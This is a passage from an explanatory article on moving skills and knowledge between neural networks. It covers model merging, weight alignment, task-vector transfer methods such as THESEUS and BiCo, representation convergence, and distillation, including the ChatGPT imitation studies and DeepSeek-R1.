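*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a rule that predicts how much merging helps a language model, and the rule fits several architectures and merging methods. As developers merge more experts, the merged model's error in predicting text falls towards a floor, and the remaining gap is roughly proportional to one over the number of experts. If the error with one expert were 0.8 above the floor (an invented number), it would be about 0.4 above with two, 0.2 with four and 0.1 with eight. Most of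 the benefit therefore comes from the first few experts. Larger models have a lower floor, so a developer with a fixed budget can choose between adding experts and starting from a bigger ancestor.

### Why unrelated networks can't simply be averaged

Everything so far depends on the networks sharing a common ancestor. Without one, averaging can destroy even a skill that both networks have. For example, two tiny networks might each have one input, x, and two hidden units that apply relu, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. The first network computes relu(x) − relu(−x). The second is the same network with its hidden units swapped.

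| Weight | Network one | Network two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to hidden unit 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Input to hidden unit 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden unit 1 to output | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Hidden unit 2 to output | −1 | 1 | 0 |

For an input of 3, the first network returns 3 − 0 = 3 and the second returns −0 + 3 = 3. Their outputs match for every other input too. But the averaged weights are all zero, so the averaged network always returns 0.

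Two networks can learn exactly the same thing but store it in different places. Fine-tuned copies of the same network mostly avoid this mismatch, because the original training has already determined what each unit does, and brief further training rarely changes that.

Li and colleagues found that the shared ancestor needs to be trained. When they skipped the seed model and started all the specialists from identical random weights, averaging the specialists gave perplexities in the thousands, which is useless for nearly any purpose. The results were best when the shared phase took up about 60% to 70% of the training. Presumably units acquire their functions early in training, and specialists trained on different text from the first step develop those functions in different units.

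Douillard and colleagues also tried starting from random weights, which raised perplexity by only about 0.1. Unlike networks trained entirely apart, their workers averaged their weights every 500 steps, so corresponding units developed the same roles. Networks can therefore develop compatible weights during training, but only if they exchange weights regularly.

A shared set of trained weights is close to the kind of standard Hanson expected AI projects to build on. Li and colleagues hoped that groups with different budgets and interests could build large language models together, with each group contributing specialist models. To average those specialists, the groups would have to agree on the seed model before starting.

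### Reordering the units

The average of the two tiny networks is easy to repair by swapping the second network's hidden units back, along with their weights. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) tried to do the same for real networks, whose units can be ordered in far more ways. They calculate that ResNet50, a common image network, has about 10^55,109 orderings of its units that all compute the same function, compared with about 10^82 atoms in the observable universe.

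They give three ways to search for a good order:

- Show both networks the same inputs and pair up the units that respond alike. This is close to Yudkowsky's suggestion of two AIs that look at the same apple at the same moment.
- Compare the weights themselves, since two units with nearly the same incoming weights probably do the same job. The best order for one layer depends on the order of its neighbours, and finding the best order for all layers at once is generally intractable. The program therefore reorders one layer at a time and repeats this until nothing changes. It needs no data and takes from seconds to a few minutes.
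- Adjust the order by training. This gave the best matches but cost far more computing.

The researchers judged the results by moving in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and measuring how far the error rose along the way. This rise is called the barrier. If it is zero, the networks in between work as well as the two at the ends. All three methods removed the barrier for networks that recognise handwritten digits. On a collection of small photographs, it disappeared for one type of network, but only after the researchers made the layers much wider than usual. On ImageNet, reordering cut the barrier by 67% but didn't remove it.

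The method failed on narrow networks and early in training. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of networks that no reordering can connect. Their failures on ordinary networks are harder to interpret. There are too many orders to check them all, so the search may have missed a good one, or the two networks may have no matching units. For example, if one network has a unit for stripes and another spreads stripes over five units that also do other things, no order will line them up. The researchers suspect something like this, because they expect unit-by-unit matching to be only a special case of a more general relationship between the networks' activity.

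One of their experiments resembles a test a commenter proposed in 2023, in which each of two networks learns something the other has mostly missed. They divided 100 kinds of object into two halves. One network trained on 20% of the pictures from the first half and 80% from the second, and the other had the opposite mix. After reordering, the averaged network had a lower error on the combined data than either original network, as measured by the probabilities it gave to the right answers. It didn't beat both of them on accuracy, and it did worse than a single network trained on all the pictures.

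This is a modest success for transferring knowledge between separately trained networks. Engineers matched the two networks' internal representations in minutes, which was much easier than Yudkowsky expected. But the networks had the same design and had both been trained on some examples of every kind of object, and averaging them still lost a good deal of performance.

Errors can build up when merging more than two networks. The original method for merging many networks matches each one in turn to the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) objects that this average may be a broken network, as in the example of the swapped units, and therefore a poor target for matching. It instead merges networks in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, so eight networks become four, then two, then one. This takes more computation, but each step matches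 two working networks.

### Interference between skills

Even with a common ancestor, two skills may require opposite changes to the same weight. If one task vector contains +0.06 for a weight and another contains −0.06, their sum contains zero, and neither skill gets the change it requires. Ilharco and colleagues found that this is rarer than one might expect. The task vectors for their image tasks were nearly at right angles to each other, so the agreements and conflicts between them roughly cancelled out. The largest exceptions were similar tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits and house numbers.

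Newer methods try to reduce the conflicts that remain. TIES, for example, discards the smallest changes and then, for each weight, keeps only the changes in the dominant direction. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) describes the ideal merged model as one that matches every separately fine-tuned model, and says that existing ways of combining task vectors still fall short of this.

The number of skills matters because they must all share one set of weights. Suppose several specialists have each moved a distance r from the ancestor, in directions at right angles to each other. The plain average of k specialists is r√(1 − 1/k) away from each of them. That is 0.71r for two specialists and 0.94r for eight, so the average of eight is hardly closer to any specialist than the ancestor is. Setting every scale to 1 keeps each specialist's change in full but also adds all the others, so with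 eight specialists the merged network is 2.6r from each of them.

Real networks lose less in a merger than they would if errors grew with the square of this distance. Under that rule, specialists that had moved twice as far from the ancestor would lose four times as much. A merger can keep 91.2% of eight specialists' accuracy only because most of the changes for one task hardly affect the others.

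The distance still matters. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging did worse than running the networks together and combining their outputs when fine-tuning had used large steps, and they designed the greedy soup partly to leave out versions that had moved too far. A specialist network that has learned a lot has probably moved a long way, so the most valuable networks to merge may also be the hardest.

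The scaling law, in which more experts give a better result, is consistent with individual skills getting worse as networks are added, because the law describes average performance across all skills. A merged network that contains two of eight skills does badly on the other six, so adding specialists raises its average over all eight even while each of the first two skills gets a little worse. A developer who cares about one skill should therefore merge fewer networks than one who wants broad competence.

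### How much of the skill arrives, and what it costs

When two specialists merge, each is both a source and a receiver, so the same number measures fidelity for one and retention for the other. The 98.9% average for pairs is excellent on both measures, but it partly reflects what the ancestor could already do. The largest CLIP network in these experiments scored 64.8% on the eight tasks before any fine-tuning, about 69% of the 94.0% its specialists averaged afterward. If the merger of all eight specialists, which kept 91.2% of their accuracy, came from this network, it preserved only about 70% of what fine-tuning had added.

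Skills that nobody tests can also get worse. Fine-tuning on the eight tasks had lowered one smaller CLIP network's accuracy on ImageNet from 63.4% to an average of 48.2%, and merging may pass on such losses along with the new skills. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* warns that a merged model may assign unreliable probabilities to its answers, even if it is as accurate as before. But the merged network in the experiment with 100 kinds of object gave more reliable probabilities than either parent.

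Merging does best on saving, which is close to 1 if the specialists already exist, because combining them takes one pass of arithmetic over the weights plus some testing to choose the scales. The testing takes little compute but needs examples of every skill, which someone who has only downloaded the weights may not have. Merging is also easy to undo, because subtracting the same scaled task vector restores the old weights. This meets the condition that Tyukin and colleagues set, which few other methods satisfy.

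Averaging during training saves time but not total computing. The eight DiLoCo workers together used as much computing as one worker training on all the text by itself, but finished in an eighth of the time, with a slightly worse network. The trade-off looks much better for a single worker, which gets most of the benefit of the other seven workers' training by occasionally exchanging weights.

Both methods require the receiving network to have a corresponding weight for each change. A task vector might raise a particular weight by 0.06, for example, but a network of a different design has no such weight, so its owner would first need some way to translate the change.

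## Translating between networks that were built differently

Even networks with no matching weights can respond to the same inputs. Engineers can give two networks the same thousand pictures, record how each responds, and look for a rule that turns one set of responses into the other. Whether a simple rule exists depends on how similarly the two networks encode the pictures.

### How alike separately trained networks are

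In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks differ in architecture, training data or type of input. The name refers to Plato, who compared the things people perceive to shadows of a deeper reality. In this sense, a photograph of a cherry and the word "cherry" are shadows of the same thing, so a capable image network and a capable language model should relate cherries to other things in similar ways.

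To compare image networks with language models, researchers used 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten others that an image network represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then measured how much the two sets of ten overlapped. A score of 1 means that the sets are always identical, and 0 means that they never overlap. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance (10 divided by 1,023). Language models that predicted text better scored higher when compared with image networks.

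*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeats the measurement with up to a million captioned pictures and finds a much weaker trend. A plausible reason is that the small collection of 1,024 pictures tests only broad categories, since a dog's nearest neighbours there may just be other animals. A million pictures include thousands of dogs, so the networks must also match on which dogs are most alike.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which larger networks can look more alike than they are. The first is through width. Some measures, such as CKA, compare all the similarities between examples at once and give positive scores even to unrelated networks. This chance score grows roughly in proportion to the number of values in the representation divided by the number of examples. The second is through depth, because researchers often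 compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks are more likely to get a high best score by chance.

They correct the score by shuffling one network's examples, so that the captions no longer match the pictures, and recalculating it many times, repeating the search for the best pair of layers each time. Only the part of the real score that exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores counts as similarity.

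After this correction, the convergence that CKA and similar measures had shown largely disappeared. The networks' nearest neighbours still matched, but the distances to them did not. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are near each other. The original evidence had already suggested this to some extent. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend with CKA, and that researchers still don't agree on what the representations are converging to.

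*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues' comparison changes two things, either of which could explain the result. The neighbour measures cover small regions and ignore distances, while the measures that no longer showed a trend cover the whole collection and use distances. Its own tests favour the use of distances as the explanation. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), agreement grew less with model size when the test required a closer match in distances.

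*From Plato to Aristotle* also notes that the idealised argument for the Platonic hypothesis implies equal distances across networks, which the neighbour measure did not test. Two networks could match on every comparison, such as whether a pear or a chair is closer to an apple, even if one places the pear twice as far from the apple as the other does.

This matters for transfer because the simplest translators leave all distances unchanged, so they can match two networks exactly only if the distances are the same in both. The evidence suggests that they often differ. But most of this debate is about images and language, and two image networks with similar training should be easier to translate between.

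### Finding the rotation

The most common translator of this kind is the solution to the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which is to find the rotation that brings one network's representations of paired examples as close as possible to the other's. The solution may also include a reflection, but it can't stretch or shrink the representations.

Suppose two networks each represent fruit with two numbers:

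| Fruit | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Pear | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Cherry | (1, 1) | ? |

A quarter turn anticlockwise moves any point (x, y) to (−y, x). It takes A's apple exactly to B's apple and A's pear exactly to B's pear. Applied to A's cherry, it predicts that B's cherry is at (−1, 1), although nobody used cherries to find the rotation.

With real networks no rotation fits perfectly, and the method looks for the one with the smallest total squared error. Let X hold A's representations, one example per row, and let Y hold B's for the same examples. The method multiplies the transpose of X by Y and factors the result:

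XᵀY = UΣVᵀ

Here U and V are rotations (or flips) and Σ is a stretch. Dropping the stretch leaves the best rotation, R = UVᵀ. In the fruit example, XᵀY is a quarter turn with no stretch, so R = XᵀY. The calculation takes one step and no training.

The method fails if B has no match for something that A represents. Suppose A uses a third number for poison, which is 0 for apples, pears and safe berries, so that a safe berry is at (1, 1, 0) and a poisonous one at (1, 1, 1). B has only two numbers, and the best fit to the apple and the pear discards the third, so both berries land at (−1, 1) and B can't distinguish them. Giving B a spare third number wouldn't help much. The rotation could put the information there, but B's later layers weren't trained to use it. Neither problem shows up when the rotation is calculated, because the examples used to calculate it still fit perfectly.

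Even a perfect rotation only determines where cherries belong in B's representation space. If A has also learned that cherries have stones, that knowledge is in the weights that act on the representation, so transferring it means transferring those weights too.

### Joining networks and comparing embeddings

Model stitching transfers whole layers and their weights. Researchers take the early layers of one network and the later layers of another, put a small new layer between them, and train only that layer. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak found that they could join networks of the same design with little loss of accuracy, even when one had learned from labelled pictures and the other without labels. A successful stitch shows that the later layers can use what the early ones provide, but the two networks may still have had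 different representations, since the new layer may have learned part of the task itself.

In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2023), Moschella and colleagues avoided training a connection by describing each item by its cosine similarity to a fixed set of reference items. Cosine similarity is 1 for two representations that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. With apple and pear as references, A's cherry has a similarity of 0.71 to each. B's cherry, at (−1, 1), also has a similarity of 0.71 to B's apple and to B's pear. Rotating a network's representations doesn't change these similarities, so a layer trained on A's descriptions can also use B's. Both networks still need to process the same reference items, and the angles between their representations need to match.

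*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method for translating between two models' embeddings without any shared items. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a whole text, which search systems use to find texts on similar subjects. Vec2vec starts with one model's embeddings of some texts and the other model's embeddings of different texts. It trains small networks to convert both kinds into a common form and back. Training rewards translations that look like genuine embeddings from the target model, that return to the original embedding when translated back, and that keep similar texts close together.

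For the best pairs of models, the translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the target model's own embeddings of the same texts. This is strong evidence that text-embedding models share a good deal of structure, because the method had no matching examples to learn from. The method is also a security risk, since someone who steals a database of embeddings could translate them and work out what the texts were about. But vec2vec only translates embeddings, and the target model learns nothing new.

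### THESEUS

To give a network a new ability, somebody has to change its weights. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, used rotations to translate task vectors. Their method, THESEUS, has five steps:

1. Fine-tune network A on a task and subtract its original weights to get the task vector.
2. Show the same calibration images to the original versions of A and B, and record the activity that enters and leaves each layer.
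3. For each layer, find one rotation from A's inputs to B's inputs and another from A's outputs to B's outputs.
4. Use the rotations to translate the change in that layer's weights.
5. Multiply the result by a scale and add it to B's weights.

The translation in step 4 is

change in B = R_outᵀ × change in A × R_in

Read from right to left, this translates B's input into A's terms, applies A's change, and translates the result back. Suppose the fruit networks' quarter turn applies to both the inputs and the outputs of a layer, and fine-tuning made A add (0, 1) to the output when the input is its vector for apple, (1, 0). The translated change makes B add (−1, 0) when the input is B's vector for apple, (0, 1).

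Rinaldi and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP network on the same eight image tasks that Ilharco and colleagues used. They translated each task vector into a wider CLIP network that had trained on a different collection of pictures. Before the transfer, the wider network averaged 58.8% on the tasks. The average rose to 64.6% with one batch of 32 calibration images and 69.5% with 50 batches. Fine-tuning the wider network directly gave 90.4%, so the transfer with 50 batches achieved about a third of the gain from direct fine-tuning.

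The gain depended on finding the correct rotations. When the researchers just filled the missing places in the task vector with zeros, the average was 58.5%, and a random change passed through the same rotations also had almost no effect. A more flexible fit that allowed stretching reduced the average to 42.4% with one batch of images. With so few examples, it can greatly magnify directions for which the examples provide little information. Forbidding stretching prevents this, even though the true relationship between the networks probably includes some.

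Gains also varied widely between tasks. Accuracy rose from 39.2% to 64.3% on house numbers but only from 84.5% to 85.2% on car models, where even direct fine-tuning reached just 87.7%.

THESEUS needs a layer in A for every layer in B. To move task vectors into a network with twice as many layers, the researchers inserted a new layer between each pair of neighbouring layers in A, made by blending the two. This reduced A's accuracy without fine-tuning to 8.5%. Task vectors from the lengthened A still raised the larger network's average accuracy from 73.6% to 80.2%, compared with 94.6% for direct fine-tuning.

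They also moved task vectors from T5-3B, a language model with three billion weights, to the smaller T5-Large. To test the result, they froze the smaller model and trained a simple classifier on top of it to judge, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. The transfer raised accuracy from 57.9% to 79.9% with 20 batches of labelled examples, but only from 81.9% to 85.8% with 100 batches. It worked less well for writing summaries, where it raised the score for overlap with reference summaries from 0.105 to 0.144, while direct fine-tuning raised it to 0.282.

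THESEUS can also speed up ordinary fine-tuning. An image network that started with the translated task vector reached in 50 steps the performance that otherwise took 150. The researchers fine-tuned the source network for 2,000 steps, so saving 100 is helpful but small for someone who intends to do the full training anyway.

### BiCo

Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, improved on this by looking at how a task vector forms. Each step of fine-tuning changes a weight in proportion to the product of two numbers. One is the activity x that enters through the weight. The other is the gradient g at the unit's output, which is how fast the error would rise if that output increased. In a simplified case, the task vector for a layer is the sum over all the steps,

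change in A = −Σ η g x

where η is the size of each step. The input side of the task vector therefore consists of activity, and the output side consists of gradients. Son and colleagues' method, BiCo, uses the same formula as THESEUS to translate the change, but it finds the output rotation by matching the two networks' gradients instead of their output activity.

In a test with two networks that had the same design but different training data, the receiving network scored 62.2% before the transfer. With 100 calibration images, matching only the inputs gave 61.2%, matching only the output gradients gave 70.5%, and matching both gave 79.7%. Direct fine-tuning gave 92.9%.

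BiCo also did better than THESEUS at transferring between networks of different sizes, and it used fewer images. The last column of the table is the gain from the transfer divided by the gain from direct fine-tuning.

| Method | Receiving network | Calibration images | Before | After transfer | After direct fine-tuning | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| THESEUS | Wider | 1,600 | 58.8% | 69.5% | 90.4% | 34% |
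| THESEUS | Wider and deeper | 320 | 73.6% | 80.2% | 94.6% | 32% |
| BiCo | Wider | 100 | 57.7% | 76.5% | 92.9% | 54% |
| BiCo | Wider and deeper | 100 | 73.0% | 83.2% | 94.7% | 47% |

For the deeper network, Son and colleagues report a starting average of 70.3%, but the eight scores they list average 73.0%. Using the corrected average, the gain is 10.2 points instead of 12.9.

The two groups also disagree about how well THESEUS works. Rinaldi and colleagues report that it gained 7.8 points in the wider network with 64 images, but it gained only 3.8 with 100 images in Son and colleagues' rerun. Rinaldi and colleagues searched for the best scale for each transfer, while Son and colleagues avoided such tuning, which may explain part of the difference. BiCo leads even without the rerun, because its score with 100 images is higher than the best score Rinaldi and colleagues report for THESEUS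 with 1,600.

BiCo needs labelled images because it uses gradients, which depend on the right answer. Someone who has labels could instead use them to fine-tune the receiving network. Son and colleagues compared BiCo with a single step of fine-tuning on the same images, which takes about as much computing. With five images per class, BiCo reached 78.5%, the single step 67.2% and THESEUS 61.7%. But few people would stop after one step, and the comparison doesn't show how many more steps fine-tuning would need to overtake BiCo.

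The labelled images work best when they cover the whole task. BiCo averaged 66.0% when all 100 images came from one class, 70.3% when they came from half the classes, and 76.5% when they were selected at random. Even the images from one class gave a gain of about eight points, so part of the correspondence between the two networks applies well beyond the images used to determine it.

### A skill or a body of knowledge

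THESEUS and BiCo show that engineers can move a small task update between networks of different sizes and recover roughly a third to a half of its benefit. They don't show that a network can receive a large body of knowledge this way. Son and colleagues found that a network's activity was very similar before and after direct fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had mostly refined what the network could already represent. A CLIP network trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures already represents shapes, colours and digits, and a task vector for traffic signs selects which of these it uses.

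The networks in these experiments also differed less than the word "architecture" suggests. They were transformers of the same general type, with different widths, depths and training data. Both papers' main results cover only the task each network had just received, so they measure fidelity but not retention.

*Transport and Merge* describes a more ambitious attempt, which moves part of a large language model's ordinary weights into a smaller model. In principle, this could transfer knowledge that no single round of fine-tuning produced. The large models were mainly Llama models with eight billion weights. The smaller models had one billion weights, and other developers had already adapted them to Malay, Indonesian, Thai, finance or medicine.

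The researchers gave both models 2,000 texts from the relevant language or field and measured how strongly each unit in one model correlated with each unit in the other. They then matched the units using optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the most efficient way to move quantities. Unlike the methods that reorder units, it allows partial matches. If a unit in the small model responds to both dates and prices, for example, its match might be 60% a unit for dates and 40% a unit for prices. A similar calculation matches the layers.

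The merge changes only a small part of the receiving model. In each layer, the researchers selected the 128 units that were most active on the texts and moved their weights part of the way towards the translated weights. Moving them about 5% to 15% of the way worked best. The researchers could then train the model further while keeping the transferred part fixed.

| Test | Original small model | After merging | After merging and further training |
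|---|---|---|---|
| Malay, average of five subject groups | 41.7% | 44.5% | 46.5% |
| Indonesian, average of four tests | 38.4% | 39.2% | 39.3% |
| Cantonese exam questions | 25.3% | 27.4% | 27.4% |
| Medicine, average of three tests | 46.3% | 46.2% | 47.9% |

These gains are small. The starting score in Cantonese is about what guessing would give on four-option questions. Merging alone did not improve medical scores on average, and much of the gain in Malay came only after further training. The models do seem to retain their existing abilities well, since their scores on general tests of common sense changed little.

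An experiment with sources of different sizes gives the clearest evidence on whether the method transfers a body of knowledge. The researchers merged the Malay model with general Llama models of one, eight and 32 billion weights, and trained it further each time. The average scores were 45.9%, 46.5% and 46.9%. The one-billion-weight source, which is no larger than the receiver, raised the average by 4.2 points, compared with 4.8 for the eight-billion-weight source. If the method were transferring much of the larger models' knowledge, the size of the source should have made a bigger difference.

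Part of the improvement may come from the further training. *Transport and Merge* compares its method with ordinary fine-tuning and distillation, and ranks it first in every field. But it reports these results only as scores rescaled within each field, which don't show how many percentage points the merge added or by how many it beat fine-tuning.

A one-billion-weight model may also be too small to hold most of what a larger one has learned, and a better translation wouldn't solve this. *Transport and Merge* acknowledges that a merge can fail even when the units match well, if the receiver lacks the capacity to absorb the new knowledge.

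### Passing internal states between running models

Models can also exchange information without changing any weights. Solved examples placed before a question shift a language model's internal state towards the task they illustrate. In *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) summarised this shift as a vector that can replace the examples when added to the model's state. They call this a task vector too, although it changes the model's activity rather than its weights. Vectors from a larger model improved smaller models' accuracy on classification tasks by 6.4%. This helps a small model that can't read many examples at once, but the vector is closer to an instruction about which task to do than to knowledge of a subject.

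Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) passed on much more information in *Cache-to-Cache*. As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results for each unit of text in a cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. The researchers trained a small network to convert one model's cache into the form another model uses and blend the two caches. The second model then answers using the result. Its answers were about three to five percentage points more accurate than when the first model sent it a written message, and took about half as long because the first model didn't have to write anything.

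This is better communication, but it isn't a transfer, because the first model has to read every new question.

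## Training one system on another system's outputs

Distillation doesn't require two networks to match internally. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) suggested that people had been slow to explore distillation because they thought of a network's knowledge as the values of its weights. The paper proposed thinking of that knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. A network with quite different weights can learn the same mapping from enough of the first network's answers.

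### What a teacher's probabilities contain

Suppose a teacher network looks at a photograph of a cat and gives a probability of 0.90 to "cat", 0.09 to "dog" and 0.01 to "car". An ordinary training label would be just "cat", with "dog" and "car" equally wrong. The teacher's probabilities also show that this cat looks much more like a dog than like a car.

Training on either kind of target uses a penalty called cross-entropy:

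H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

Here p is the target and q is the student's set of probabilities. For a bare label, p is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest, so only the student's probability for "cat" matters. Two students show the difference:

| Student | Cat | Dog | Car | Penalty using the label | Penalty using the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.358 |
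| B | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.105 | 0.533 |

Both students get the same penalty when scored against the label, although B confuses cats with cars. The teacher's probabilities give A a lower penalty than B, and no student could get a lower one with this teacher.

Teachers are often far more confident than this. Hinton and his co-authors describe a handwritten 2 to which a network might give one chance in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. Numbers this small hardly affect the penalty, so the method enlarges them. A network first calculates a score z for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities:

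qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Raising it to 2 changes the teacher's probabilities for the cat photograph to about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The student trains at the same raised temperature and goes back to 1 afterwards. If the right answers are known, the full loss combines both kinds of target:

loss = (1 − w) · T² · H(teacher at T, student at T) + w · H(label, student at 1)

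A small weight w on the labels usually works best. A higher temperature shrinks the training signal from the teacher by a factor of roughly T², and multiplying by T² compensates for this.

Hinton and colleagues tested training one network on another's outputs, using handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained only on labels made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74 errors, which closed about 91% of the gap.

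They then removed every 3 from the images used to train the student. It still recognised 87% of the 3s in the test. Because it had never seen a 3, its general tendency to answer "3" was too low, and after they corrected this it recognised 98.6%. They chose the size of the correction using the test images, so the second figure somewhat overstates the student's accuracy. Even so, the student had learned most of what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

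In speech recognition, a student network trained on labels for 3% of the data correctly identified 44.5% of short slices of sound. With the same 3% and a teacher network's probabilities, it identified 57.0%, close to the 58.9% it reached with labels for all the data. The teacher had trained on all the data, and its probabilities conveyed most of what the student would have learned from the other 97%.

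### Probabilities, text and written reasoning

For a language model, the classes are all the possible next units of text, and the teacher gives each one a probability. Someone who runs an open-weight teacher can read all these probabilities. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) note in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that users of a closed model usually see only the text it produces.

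Each piece of text the teacher writes is a random draw from its probabilities. If asked about the cat photograph many times, the teacher would answer "cat" about nine times out of ten. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, points out that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the probabilities, so a student could in principle learn the same thing from text alone. The student would need much more text, though, because an answer with a probability of 0.01 turns up only about once in a hundred draws. *TokAlign* (2025) found that, on 235 million units of text, training on the teacher's probabilities did up to 4.4% better than training on its text.

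The teacher's text can also include its written reasoning. A student learns little from the bare answer to a contest problem, but a page of working gives it many steps to imitate, and it can then write out similar steps on new problems. This makes reasoning especially valuable to someone who can't see the teacher's output probabilities.

### The attempts to imitate ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. To check this, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens, using conversations that people had posted online.

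Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Tests of specific abilities gave different results. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Student | Before imitation | After training on broad conversations | After training on 6,000 similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 17% | 10% | 22% |
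| 13 billion weights | 20% | 15% | 27% |

Broad imitation made the models worse at answering factual questions and didn't improve their coding or their scores on exam questions, but it transferred style very well. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%, compared with 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The imitation models' answers sounded confident and well organised, which was evidently enough to mislead raters who didn't know the subject.

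Narrow imitation was far more successful, and the larger model closed about 64% of its gap to ChatGPT. But 6,000 questions can't contain many of the facts in the test, so the model probably learned to give short, direct answers from what it had already read. Gudibande and colleagues favour this view of fine-tuning in general. They also warn that training a model on answers it has no basis for knowing may teach it to guess.

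"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" concluded that open-source developers would gain more from better starting models than from more imitation. Its imitation data was roughly a thousand times smaller than a model's original training data, so the result is weak evidence about distillation on a larger scale.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

Less than two years later, DeepSeek used distillation to transfer a difficult skill, reasoning at length. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned this skill through reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek then used the model to produce 800,000 samples and fine-tuned smaller open-weight models on them.

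DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could have learned the skill directly. It trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It trained another copy only on the samples from R1.

| Test | Reinforcement learning on the 32B model | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
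| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, so the distilled model's fidelity on that test was 91%. This is much higher than the fidelity of the ChatGPT imitations, probably because the samples included reasoning, the starting model was stronger, and the samples covered the subjects tested, as in narrow imitation. Contest mathematics also depends more on method than on stored facts, which probably helped. Distillation's advantage was far smaller on GPQA, which requires more knowledge of science.

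The comparison leaves out the training of R1, a much larger model that had to learn the skill by reinforcement learning before anyone could distil it. DeepSeek says that going beyond current limits may still take stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning.

The other students' results varied widely with the model being trained. Qwen models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights scored 28.9%, 55.5%, 69.7% and 72.6% on AIME after training on R1's samples. A Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 70.0%, about the same as the Qwen model a fifth of its size. Size alone evidently did not determine the scores, and what each model had learned beforehand probably explains much of the difference.

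### Grading the student's own work

A student that trains only on its teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. On-policy distillation has the teacher grade the student's games instead:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads it and calculates how likely it would have been to write each unit of text at that point.
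3. The penalty for each unit is ln(student's probability) − ln(teacher's probability).
4. Training makes the units with high penalties less likely.

If the student gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the penalty is ln 10, or about 2.3. If the teacher instead gives it 0.9, the penalty is about −0.6, and training makes the word more likely.

In one example, a student model treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The words that began an error in the reasoning received the highest penalties. The final answer was wrong but received almost no penalty, because it followed from the earlier reasoning. Reinforcement learning would have indicated only that the whole attempt had failed.

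The method needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the teacher didn't write, so it works better with open-weight teachers and a company's own models than with a rival's closed ones.

Thinking Machines Lab cites a comparison by Alibaba's Qwen team, which started from a model with eight billion weights that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU-hours, about 90% fewer, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

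Thinking Machines Lab ran its own version, which raised a similar model's score from 60% to 70%. The company estimates that this took about a ninth of the computation needed for further training on a teacher's text if the text already exists, or a thirtieth if the teacher must first write it. It didn't carry out that longer training, but estimated the computation required by extending a trend. The company also offers a training service that customers can use for this method.

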